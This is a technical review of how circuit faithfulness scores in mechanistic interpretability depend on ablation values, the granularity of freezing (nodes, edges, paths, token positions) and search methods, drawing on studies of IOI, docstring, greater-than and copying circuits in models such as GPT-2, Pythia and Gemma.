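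Zhang and colleagues also looked for components to add to the manual IOI circuit so that it would reproduce more of the model's errors. Using mean ablation, they chose 63 additions, each an attention head at a particular token position. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on successes from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3% agreement on errors. With donor values, the chosen additions raised agreement on errors from 40.9% to 60.9% and agreement on successes from 91.4% to 97.7%. The additions therefore still helped, but the gain on errors was about a third as large as with mean ablation.

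Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence, which should be irrelevant to who receives it. In one test, the researchers replaced the information these heads took from the object with the information they took when the object in the same sentence was "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. An ABC prompt can differ from the clean prompt in its objects and places as well as its names, so freezing these heads at ABC values removes one cause of the model's mistakes along with the information about names.

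### How much of the model is frozen

*Circuit Condensation* tests circuits that keep a very small share of the model. Its method trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, so that a behaviour can run through fewer edges while every removed edge carries its value from the corrupted run. With those values, the final docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B pick the right argument on 97% to 100% of test prompts.

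With averages as the substitute values, a 64-edge docstring circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge one in Llama-3.2-3B got every prompt wrong, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still got 92% right. Random guessing among the four arguments would get 25% right, so the first two circuits were systematically wrong, as if the frozen values favoured a particular wrong argument. Those two circuits keep about 1.8% and 2.5% of their models' edges, while the Llama-3.2-1B circuit keeps 5.7%.

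According to *Circuit Condensation*, this pattern is consistent with circuits becoming more sensitive to the substitute value as the experimenter freezes more edges. Three circuits in three models cannot establish a trend. The adapters were also trained alongside corrupted-run values and may depend on them. But circuits in the unmodified models were similarly sensitive when they left out a comparable share of edges, and the circuits whose scores changed little under other values generally kept most of the graph's edges.

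There is a plausible reason for such a trend. Changing the substitute values from ã to ã′ directly changes the total that a later component reads by

Σ (ã′ − ã)

summed over all the frozen contributions to that total. With more terms in the sum, the change is usually larger, and there are fewer normally computed contributions to offset it. The component's own output may then change, which affects everything that reads from it.

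The results of Zhang and colleagues support this explanation on one task but not the other. Among their edge-level IOI circuits, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks as the circuits get larger, from 0.52 for the Edge Pruning circuits to 0.30 for the 402-edge circuit and 0.08 for the 6,498-edge circuit. On the docstring task, the gap grows with circuit size, from 0.12 with 52 edges to 0.28 with 129 and 0.39 with 500. The share of frozen edges must therefore be only one of several influences on the gap.

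### Results that hold under a change of value

Li and Subramani first ran their main experiments with zeros, then repeated them with averages and reached the same conclusions. They studied six tasks in five models, freezing a circuit and letting the rest of the model run normally. For each task, they measured the drop in accuracy from freezing its own circuit and from freezing each of the other five tasks' circuits, which gives 180 drops across the five models. They measured each drop once with zeros and once with averages over the task's corrupted prompts. The two sets of drops had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the researchers had found the circuits.

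The averages were also close, which matters because a high correlation alone would not rule out one kind of value doing uniformly more damage. The table shows the results for circuits found with EAP-IG. Necessity is the accuracy lost beyond the loss in the random control, as a share of the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more points of accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is frozen than when another task's circuit is.

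| EAP-IG circuits | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, averages | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Individual neurons | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |

Li and Subramani concluded that circuits of heads and MLP blocks matter to a task but are not specific to it, while circuits of neurons are much more specific. The results support this with either kind of substitute value.

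The scores may be stable partly because the damage is so severe that the substitute value hardly matters. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuits contain roughly 20 or more of the model's 26 MLP blocks. A model is likely to fail after losing most of its MLP blocks, whether they output zeros or averages. The comparison also leaves out donor values, which produced the lowest scores for the manual IOI and docstring circuits.

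Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, use two different interventions to support a claim about a few attention heads. They gave Gemma-2 9B sums whose answers were one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by an unfinished sum such as "3+3=". With 16 examples, the model continued the pattern 86% of the time. They then replaced the outputs of six attention heads with those heads' outputs on a prompt of ordinary sums, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

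The donor matters to this result because it supplies the heads' outputs from a run in which the model does ordinary addition. Zeros or averages might also have stopped the model from adding one, but they would not have supplied those outputs. In the second experiment, Ye and colleagues added outputs without replacing any. They took a prompt such as "2=2" followed by "3=", where the model should repeat the number, and added the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones, which pushed the model towards answering 4. The claim that the heads carry an instruction to add one therefore does not depend on a single choice of substitute value. The full circuit was less convincing, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not perfectly satisfy the tests of faithfulness and completeness.

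### Why freezing the circuit is often more stable

Both of these studies freeze the circuit or a few of its heads, whereas the unstable faithfulness scores come from freezing the complement. The result of freezing the circuit depends mainly on the information that the substitute removes. Zeros and averages over a whole dataset remove the same information, so they should often agree. Freezing the complement makes the circuit run on whatever the substitutes keep or add, which is where zeros, averages and donors differ most.

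The effect of the substitute value also depends on the measure. Li and Subramani compare the circuit with a random set frozen at the same kind of value, so any general damage from that value tends to cancel. It also tends to cancel in the comparison between errors and near misses on IOI, which was fairly stable for the manual circuit even though the rest of the model was frozen. A faithfulness score has no such control, and normalising it corrects for what the frozen values produce on their own, but not for how they change the behaviour of the circuit's components.

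Neither freezing the circuit nor adding a control guarantees a stable result. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, the necessity of neuron circuits found with relevance patching fell from 0.49 when the substitute values were zeros to 0.36 when they were averages. The score of the 6,498-edge IOI circuit, tested by freezing everything outside it, stayed between 0.905 and 0.987 under all three kinds of substitute value.

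## Freezing components, connections or token positions

A circuit's score can also depend on which parts of the model the substitute values replace, even when the values themselves stay the same. They can replace whole components, single connections or complete paths, at every token position or only at some.

### Nodes, edges and paths

Node-level freezing replaces a component's output for every later component that reads it. Edge-level freezing replaces the output for only one later component, so the same attention head can send its computed output to one component and a substitute to another.

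A graph with four nodes shows why this matters. The input node I outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Component A reads I, component B reads both I and A, and the output node O adds A and B to give the logit difference y:

A = 2I
B = I + A
y = A + B

On the clean prompt, A = 2, B = 3 and y = 5. On the corrupted prompt, everything is 0. Suppose the proposed circuit is the chain I → A → B → O, which leaves out the edges I → B and A → O. All four nodes are in the chain, so a node-level test freezes nothing and the circuit scores 100%. An edge-level test sets the two missing edges to their corrupted values of 0. B then outputs 2, O receives nothing directly from A, and y = 2, so the circuit scores 40%.

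Most proposed circuits leave out many nodes, and a node-level test freezes these. But the remaining nodes can still use any connection between them, including those left out of the circuit. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a set of nodes and edges, yet their formula for running it sets only nodes to their averages. As written, the formula gives the same score to any two circuits with the same nodes, even if their edges differ.

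Path-level freezing is finer still. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, rewrite the model so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The network has four paths, so the rewritten version takes four inputs:

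G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

An experimenter can test the claim that f₁ does not use f₀'s output by giving x₃ the corrupted prompt and the other three inputs the clean one. If the claim is right, the output should not change.

In this network, freezing the edge from f₀ to f₁ would have the same effect. Freezing edges and freezing paths can give different results when a component has several inputs and several outputs. Suppose head H reads from P and Q and sends its output to R and S, and a researcher claims that only the paths P → H → R and Q → H → S matter. An edge-level test has to keep all four edges, which also lets information from P reach S. A path-level test can block that route by running separate copies of H.

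*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) used this kind of control on prompts where the model has to name a year that comes after the year a war began. In one example the paper describes, altered information from attention layer 10 goes through the MLP block of the same layer, then reaches the output either directly or through the next MLP block. Every other route keeps its normal values, so any change in the output must have come through those two routes.

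Path-level tests can be hard to pass. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied one to the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. In a two-layer model, the paths in the simplest version of that account explained 28.2% of the two induction heads' effect on the model's loss. The figure rose to 48.6% when the researchers added paths through which other first-layer heads pass on information about the same tokens.

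### Token positions

Wang and colleagues define a node in their IOI circuit as a head at a particular token position. For example, the name mover heads belong to the circuit only at the last position, and the test freezes them everywhere else. The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%, but only 1.1% of head-position pairs.

Wang and colleagues also specified the edges that join these heads, but they obtained their score of 87% by freezing nodes. This left omitted connections active, such as those that run directly to the name mover heads from heads that pass information to the next token. When Miller and colleagues froze edges instead, the scores rose substantially. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which froze edges and distinguished between token positions, had a median score well above 100%. The connections that stay active only in the node-level test must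 therefore, on balance, reduce the model's preference for the right name, as the negative name mover heads do.

Scores consistently fell when Miller and colleagues ignored token positions and ran each part of the circuit at every position. This also restores parts of the model that the original hypothesis leaves out, and these again seem to work against the right answer.

Heimersheim and Janiak had specified token positions for the docstring circuit but had not used them in their test. When Miller and colleagues did use them, this circuit's scores, by contrast, dropped sharply with both nodes and edges. They infer that the circuit's components also contribute significantly at other positions.

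Freezing by position can even supply part of the answer. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts with an extra sentence such as "Mary was happy", so that both names occur twice. If the model only removes repeated names, it should have no name left to output. The circuit nevertheless had a logit difference of 2.722, against 2.118 for the full model, which gives a faithfulness score of 1.285. The score was 2.586 when the right name appeared three times and 0.895 on ordinary IOI prompts.

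Nainani and colleagues traced the high scores to the freezing itself. The circuit includes the heads that detect repeated names, but only at the second mention of the wrong name. The test held those heads at average values at the second mention of the right name, so the circuit received a signal to suppress the wrong name but none to suppress the right one. In the full model, a later head that uses these signals divides its attention between the two repeated names. In the circuit, that head attends mainly to the wrong name, which the name mover heads then avoid. This can't explain the high scores that Miller and colleagues found, because ordinary IOI prompts repeat only one name, but it shows how a position-specific test can make a circuit look more capable than the full model.

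Ignoring positions can also make a circuit much larger than the task requires. On the greater-than task, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports circuits that specify positions and are about as faithful as circuits that ignore them, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much a coarser test can add to a circuit's accuracy. Their models read five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and had to predict the target. In the corrupted prompt, random words replaced the repeated five. The researchers drew words from four frequency bands in the models' training data, with a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters),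 producing 75 circuits.

One experiment tested whether models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands shared on average only 37% of their combined edges, but two circuits from the same band shared only 39%. Edges found for just one band helped on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as they did on their own band.

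Bayat Makou and colleagues' coarser test, source-level evaluation, is close to node-level freezing. If a component is the source of at least one edge in the circuit, the test keeps all of its outgoing edges. They compared this with edge-level evaluation on the universal core, their name for the edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions. The table gives the percentage of test prompts answered correctly, with the edge-level accuracy of the complete circuits for comparison.

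| Model | Core, edge-level | Core, source-level | Difference (points) | Complete circuit, edge-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 29.5 | 51.3 | 21.8 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 61.8 | 95.4 | 33.6 | 92.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 51.4 | 98.9 | 47.5 | 96.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 41.7 | 99.1 | 57.4 | 93.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12.4 | 97.4 | 85.0 | 87.9 |

In every model, the core does better under source-level evaluation than the complete circuit does under edge-level evaluation. A researcher who ran only the source-level test on Pythia-1.4B would conclude that the core was enough for the task, although the model gets 12.4% of prompts right with those edges alone. The missing edges were mostly ones that ACDC had selected in three or four of the five conditions. Adding them closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the complete circuit in the four larger models.

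The 85-point difference therefore comes from a circuit that is incomplete by construction. With corrupted-run values, the complete circuits in the four larger models score 88% to 96% at edge level, so a source-level test could add at most about 12 points. The gap was larger with zeros, which reduced edge-level accuracy in the three largest models to 0.5% or less but left source-level accuracy between 35% and 90%.

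Bayat Makou and colleagues also changed the substitute value to check a smaller result. When they added a band's own edges to the core, accuracy rose slightly more on that band than on the other conditions. With corrupted-run values, this advantage was statistically significant in all five models. With zeros it almost vanished, and with averages it was not significant in any model (p ≥ 0.093). They concluded that the advantage looked like a product of the corrupted-run values. Subtracting the average gain on the other conditions from the gain on the band itself gives these figures, in percentage points:

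| Model | Corrupted-run values | Zeros | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

These figures don't support the conclusion very well. With zeros, the three largest models got almost every prompt wrong, so no advantage could appear, as the researchers acknowledge. With averages, the estimated advantage in those models was larger than with corrupted-run values, and it missed statistical significance only because the results varied more.

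On a second task, subject–verb agreement, one model had a significant advantage of 1.9 points with corrupted-run values and almost none with zeros or averages. But when the researchers compared the kinds of value directly, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They point out that a result can be significant under one intervention and not under another even when the two results don't differ significantly. The same caution applies to the copying task.

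Their wider claim, that models process rare and common words through the same mechanism, has better support. In the four larger models, they replaced the internal state at the last position with the state from a prompt in another band. The model then gave the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. They also trained small transformers to answer in two ways, by copying or from memory, and confirmed that six of them used separate components for each. In those six, edges specific to one way of answering did not help with the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

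### Why the coarser test raised one score and lowered the other

Keeping extra connections raised accuracy on the copying task but lowered the logit difference on IOI. The four-node graph can reproduce either effect, depending on the sign of A's direct contribution to O. With the original sign, a node-level test of the chain scored 100% and an edge-level test scored 40%. If O instead subtracts A's direct contribution, so that y = B − A, the full model's logit difference is 3 − 2 = 1. The node-level test still scores 100%, but the edge-level test removes the opposing connection and gives y = 2, or 200%.

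In both versions, the extra connections return the circuit's output to the full model's level, raising it in one case and lowering it in the other. Something similar probably happened in the two studies. The core lacked edges that helped with copying, and source-level evaluation restored many of them. The IOI circuit lacked connections that counted against the right name, and node-level freezing left those active.

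Scores also depend on the measure used. The percentage of logit difference recovered can exceed 100%, but accuracy cannot, and accuracy counts a circuit that barely favours the right answer the same as one that strongly favours it. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scores as the main measure, with source-level scores as an upper bound. Their accuracy figures fit this recommendation, but in IOI a coarser test does not give an upper bound on the logit difference recovered.

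### Freezing the complement or restoring the circuit

One way to test a circuit is to run the model on a clean input and freeze everything outside the circuit at its values from a corrupted run. Another is to run the model on the corrupted input and restore the circuit's clean values. The second test leaves the rest of the model unfrozen, so clean information can reach the output through it, and the two tests can give the same circuit different scores.

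In the four-node graph with its original sign, if the proposed circuit is I → A → O, then B is in the complement. In a clean run with B frozen at its corrupted value of 0, y = 2 + 0 = 2, a score of 40%. In a corrupted run with A restored to its clean value of 2 and B not frozen, B receives 0 from I and 2 from A and outputs 2, so y = 2 + 2 = 4, a score of 80%. The additional 40 points come from clean information that left the circuit at A and reached the output through B.

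A restored value can also contain information that reached the component from outside the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". In a corrupted run, restoring the neuron alone brings the behaviour back, because its clean value already reflects what the head and the two words contributed. A researcher who relied on this test could leave the head out of the circuit. If the experimenter works with paths and freezes the rest of the model during a clean run, the connections from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron and from "Peace" to the neuron all have to stay.

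Restoration is still useful when searching for individual components. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a component that needs both of its inputs with one that needs only one of them. If both are needed, corrupting either input in a clean run breaks the behaviour, while restoring just one in a corrupted run has no effect. If either is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, while corrupting one has no effect because the other is still intact.

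Corrupting the paths outside a circuit and restoring the paths inside it are the same experiment when the experimenter controls every path separately. In the rewritten network of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the circuit's paths receive the clean prompt and all other paths receive the corrupted one, whether the experimenter starts with four clean inputs and corrupts some or starts with four corrupted inputs and cleans some. The scores differ only when a restored component can send its value along paths outside the circuit, or when that value was computed using such paths.

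### Testing a circuit at the level at which it is stated

Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit of edges by freezing edges, and distinguishing token positions in the test if the circuit does. In the four-node chain, for example, the node-level score of 100% supports the claim that these nodes are enough when they can communicate freely, but the researcher had claimed that three particular edges were enough. By this rule, the published IOI and docstring tests checked weaker claims than those made about the circuits, because both circuits specified edges and both tests froze nodes.

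The rule does not specify what counts as an edge. Because Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running, a connection between two heads in their graph can pass through any MLP blocks between them. GPT-2 small still did well on IOI when they froze almost any single MLP block, but it could not do the task when they froze all the MLP blocks after the first layer. The edges in their graph therefore include computation that the task needs. If MLP blocks were nodes, the same circuit would need more parts or would get a different score.

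Miller and colleagues divide the graph differently, giving each attention head three separate inputs. The query and key inputs determine where the head attends, and the value input determines what it copies. In the IOI circuit, the heads that steer the name mover heads away from the repeated name do so through the name mover heads' queries. An edge-level test that doesn't separate the inputs would also let those heads influence what the name mover heads copy.

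The rule is often impossible to follow for claims about whole paths. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP block or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer, so the model's 12 layers contain 26¹² (about 10¹⁷) paths, before counting token positions. Miller and colleagues left path-level tests out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

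A test can also match the circuit and still be too coarse for the question. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to keep or remove each edge at all token positions together, so their edge-level test, which doesn't separate positions either, matches the circuit. But if rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, a circuit found for one would still work for the other, and the test would not detect the difference. When they checked how the importance of shared edges was spread across the five repeated positions, they found small but statistically significant differences between the frequency bands.

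## Which circuit is found and which is preferred

Researchers use faithfulness scores to find circuits as well as to test them. An automated search tries many subsets of a model and keeps those that score well, so changing the freezing policy can change which circuit it returns. The policy can also affect which circuit researchers prefer when they use the score to choose between several circuits for the same behaviour.

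### Search in a model with a known algorithm

Tracr compiles programs into the weights of tiny transformers, so researchers can check the result of a circuit search against a known answer. The transformer described earlier, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's, is a Tracr model called X-Proportion. Its program uses only the MLP block in the first layer and the attention head in the second, so only the edges connecting the input, that block, that head and the output could matter.

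Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods. ACDC tests edges one at a time, starting from the output. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components it can freeze while keeping the KL divergence low. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate how much freezing each component would matter. All three use donor values or approximate their effect, but the answer key they were scored against listed the edges that the model needs under zero ablation.

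The answer key therefore included the edge that supplies the attention head with token positions. This edge matters under zero ablation but, as explained earlier, not under resampling. A search with donor values should leave it out, but gets a lower score against that key for doing so.

Miller and colleagues scored the methods against two answer keys, one for zero ablation and one for resampling. They varied the threshold for keeping an edge and compared the share of correct edges found with the share of incorrect edges included. None of the three methods fully recovered the zero-ablation circuit, but all of them recovered the resampling circuit perfectly, ranking every edge in the key above every edge outside it. They had also rewritten two of the methods to score edges directly, because the originals scored nodes and then kept every edge between important ones. That change could not have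 helped with the position edge, because no method can detect an edge through an intervention that has no effect.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit. So when a benchmark measures overlap with a published circuit that was found under a different policy, a low overlap may reflect the difference in policy rather than a failure of the search.

### Searching GPT-2 small with four kinds of value

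Li and Janson treat circuit search as an optimisation problem. In slightly altered notation, they look for the circuit C that minimises

E[L(F_C(x), M(x))] + R(C)

F_C(x) is the output with everything outside C frozen at substitute values, L is again the KL divergence, and R(C) is a penalty that grows with the number of edges. The substitute values affect F_C(x), so changing them changes the search problem.

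GPT-2 small has far too many edges for anyone to try every subset. Li and Janson's search method, uniform gradient sampling, gives each edge k a coefficient α_k between 0 and 1 and sends this mixture along the edge:

α_k a(x) + (1 − α_k) ã

A coefficient α_k of 1 keeps edge k, and a coefficient of 0 freezes it. During the search, the method draws each coefficient at random, and at least three-quarters of the draws are exactly 0 or 1. The average draw is θ_k, the current estimate of the probability that the edge belongs in the circuit. Gradient descent raises or lowers θ_k using the draws between 0 and 1, which show how the loss responds to small changes in α_k. With values from ABC prompts, the method found a 385-edge IOI circuit with a KL divergence of 0.220, 48% lower than that of the best ACDC circuit of comparable size.

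A gradual method like this can also search with optimal constants, because gradient descent can adjust the constants and the coefficients together. ACDC can't in practice, because it would have to fit a new set of constants for every edge it tested for removal.

Li and Janson compared the best IOI circuits of 1,000 edges. With optimal constants, the loss was 32% lower than with corrupted-prompt values, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with random donors. Setting the loss with optimal constants to 1 gives these relative losses:

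| Substitute value | Relative loss of the best 1,000-edge circuit |
|---|---|
| Optimal constant | 1.0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 1.5 |
| Mean | 2.6 |
| Random donor | 8.3 |

Part of this order was certain in advance, because neither the mean nor random donors can give a lower loss than optimal constants for any given circuit. The lowest loss over all circuits must therefore also be no higher with optimal constants, provided that the searches work equally well. This reasoning doesn't give the size of the gaps, and it doesn't cover corrupted-prompt values, which depend on the prompt being tested.

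The gap in loss between the circuits researchers found by hand and the best circuits found by search depends on the values given to the rest of the model. With optimal constants, the best IOI circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the manual one, and the best greater-than circuit had 42% less. With each of the other kinds of value, the search found circuits that were smaller than the manual ones and had 84% to 85% less loss on IOI and 70% to 84% less on greater-than.

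Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits probably contain the important components, because researchers chose them after studying the mechanism closely. If so, the other policies make these circuits look worse than they are. But if fitted constants compensate for what a circuit lacks, they may help a poor circuit more than a good one, which would narrow the gap even if the manual circuits were seriously incomplete.

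### Searching with one value and testing with another

The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues gave a different result for optimal constants. Circuits found with them scored about the same as circuits found with averages, and both did worse than circuits found with corrupted-prompt values. However, the benchmark tests every circuit with corrupted-prompt values, so only the circuits found with those values were tested the same way they were found. Li and Janson tested each circuit with the kind of value used to find it. The two results are compatible, and neither shows which kind of value leads to the circuit closest to the model's own mechanism.

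Circuits can score much higher when tested with the same kind of values used to find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for subject–verb agreement circuits using corrupted-run values, and the circuits' accuracy fell to between 33% and 51% when tested with zeros.

Mueller and colleagues also point out that the choice of corrupted prompt partly defines the task. If the corrupted IOI prompt replaces one name with a random one, the circuit has to rank the right name above that random name. That task differs from picking the right name out of all possible words, and a search may find different edges for it.

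Two searches can also return different circuits for reasons unrelated to the substitute values. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes repeated runs of ACDC with the same threshold, some with values from other prompts and some with zeros. The repeats differed only in the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within each layer, but the circuits changed substantially. A researcher would therefore need to know how much circuits vary between runs with the same values before attributing a difference between two circuits to the values.

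### Smaller circuits under zero ablation

Search methods are often judged by how small a circuit they find at a given loss. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* uses this measure for transformers whose weights are mostly zero. It finds circuits using mean ablation, which holds each removed node at its average over the pretraining data. In a 2026 replication on three simple language tasks, setting removed nodes to zero instead usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss.

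The smaller circuits were not clearly better explanations. The same replication used zero ablation to search for a circuit that followed a meaningless rule: output "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough to follow the rule more than 95% of the time, while the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. The search could therefore assemble a circuit for a behaviour that there was no reason to expect the original model to have learned.

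Another test used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The circuit search used only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit could do well on these by choosing the pronoun that did *not* match the second name, and many of the circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it must have chosen the pronoun some other way.

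These tests all used zeros, so they leave open whether averages would have avoided the problem. They show why a smaller circuit at the same loss is weak evidence for a policy, since a policy can reduce circuit size by giving the search more ways to combine frozen and unfrozen components into the right output.

### Ranking circuits of equal size

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether a faithfulness score can favour the worse of two circuits of the same size.

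The experiment used published circuits for four tasks (IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and acronym completion) and the known circuits built into ten small models from the InterpBench benchmark. Rivals to each reference circuit replaced some of its components with the same number from outside it. The swaps ranged from a single component to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions for each amount where possible. No search method was involved, so any fault in the ranking had to come from the evaluation.

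The faithfulness score of a circuit S under freezing policy a was the negative of its average KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts:

F_a(S) = −E[D_KL(p_M ‖ p_(S,a))]

Geng and colleagues then measured each circuit's behaviour, Q(S), on 100 new prompts. For most tasks, Q is the percentage of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including when the model is wrong. For the greater-than task, it is the percentage of answers that name a later year. They always computed Q with donor values, using three donors per prompt.

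A score misranks a pair of circuits, B and W, if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F_a(W) > F_a(B)

B does better on the new prompts, but W gets the higher faithfulness score. The table shows how often this happened on the four tasks with published circuits, as a percentage of all pairs.

| Task | Pair | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Reference and rival | 4.4 | 33.9 | 3.9 |
| IOI | Two rivals | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
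| Greater-than | Reference and rival | 1.7 | 1.7 | 55.6 |
| Greater-than | Two rivals | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring | Reference and rival | 8.7 | 14.0 | 29.3 |
| Docstring | Two rivals | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym | Reference and rival | 5.8 | 15.8 | 5.8 |
| Acronym | Two rivals | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On the greater-than task, zero ablation misranked more than half of the circuit pairs. Geng and colleagues made rival circuits by swapping half of the reference circuit's edges. These rivals named a later year only 56% of the time on average, against 99.7% for the reference, yet zero ablation misranked the rival and the reference in 26 of 30 comparisons.

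Zeros sometimes gave better rankings than averages. In comparisons with the IOI reference circuit, scores computed with averages misranked 33.9% of pairs, while those computed with zeros misranked only 3.9%. Most of the errors with averages came after moderate changes to the circuit. Scores computed with averages misranked 2 of 30 comparisons after a single swap, 25 of 30 after swaps of 5% of the edges, and none after swaps of 50%.

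The IOI result also depends on the measure. Averages were worse than zeros under KL divergence, but the order reversed when Geng and colleagues repeated the analysis with a logit-difference score. Using averages then misranked 9 of the 180 comparisons with the reference, and using zeros misranked 142. Their logit-difference score keeps rising as the gap between right and wrong answers grows, even past the gap in the full model. A rival could therefore score higher than the reference by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, which may explain part of the reversal.

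### Choosing among the results of a search

Random swaps may produce circuits that no researcher would consider, so Geng and colleagues also compared circuits found by real search methods. They ran ACDC, EAP-IG, EAP (a simpler gradient method) and Edge-SP (subnetwork probing applied to edges) 30 times each per task, and took circuits of the same size as the reference. On the four tasks with published circuits, they compared pairs of circuits found by the same method. With donor values, the KL score misranked 13.2% of the pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG.

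The preferred circuit also changed with the values. For EAP-IG, the rate rose from 24.4% with donor values to 46.2% with averages. On IOI, the score misranked all 30 comparisons between the reference and an ACDC circuit when the values were averages, but none when they were donor values or zeros. When the score was logit difference, it misranked all 30 with zeros and none with averages.

A misranking rate weights tiny and large differences in Q equally, so the next table also gives the share of pairs in which the higher-scoring circuit was at least five percentage points worse on Q. The table pools pairs of rivals, or pairs of search outputs, over the four tasks.

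| Circuits | Policy | Misranked | Misranked by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | Resample | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Random swaps | Mean | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| Random swaps | Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| Search outputs | Resample | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| Search outputs | Mean | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| Search outputs | Zero | 41.2% | 9.5% |

With donor values, search outputs were misranked much more often than random swaps, but serious mistakes were equally rare. Circuits from the same search method tend to be close in quality, which makes them hard to rank but also makes a wrong choice matter less. The median loss among misranked search outputs was only 0.67 points with donors. On a task with one answer per prompt, 100 prompts with three donors each give 300 answers, so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers, which a new sample of prompts could easily reverse.

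### Restoring signals from the full model

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to context distortion, their term for how freezing changes the inputs to the circuit's components. A circuit could score well because it happens to work with the altered inputs, even if a rival resembles the full model more closely.

To test this, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs from the search outputs, 50 with donor values, 25 with averages and 25 with zeros. The circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 points on Q, and the worse one had the better KL score on both the validation and the test prompts. They then partly undid the freezing by giving some connections outside the circuits the values they have in the full model on the same prompt. The other outside connections kept their substitutes, and the circuits did not change.

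The researchers grouped these connections by the component that receives them. They tried ten random selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%, and drew smaller selections from larger ones that had worked. They counted a repair only if the same selection gave the better circuit the better score on both sets of prompts.

They repaired 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 with donor values. In 60 cases, selecting about 5% of the groups was enough. The typical successful selection of this size restored 17 connections into a single component.

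The rankings depend on the values given to a small number of connections. It is harder to say whether freezing had distorted them. Each case allowed up to 50 attempts, and if every attempt had an independent 10% chance of reversing the ranking, at least one would succeed in 99.5% of cases. The attempts were not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a high success rate is not surprising in itself. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. A useful control would be to apply the same procedure to correctly ranked pairs. If it reversed those just as often, the experiment would show that rankings are easy to disturb, not that freezing had pushed them in the wrong direction.

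Restored connections also carry information from the clean prompt, possibly including the answer. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and present restoration as a diagnostic, not as a better way to score circuits.

### When the standard is itself a resampling score

The weakest point in the argument is Q, which Geng and colleagues use to decide which circuit is better. They compute Q with the complement frozen at donor values, so it is another measure of faithfulness under resampling. A score that also uses donors is likely to agree with Q more often than one that uses averages or zeros. The rise in the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4% on greater-than shows that zero ablation and resampling often disagree, but not which is right. If Q used zeros, resampling might have the high misranking rate.

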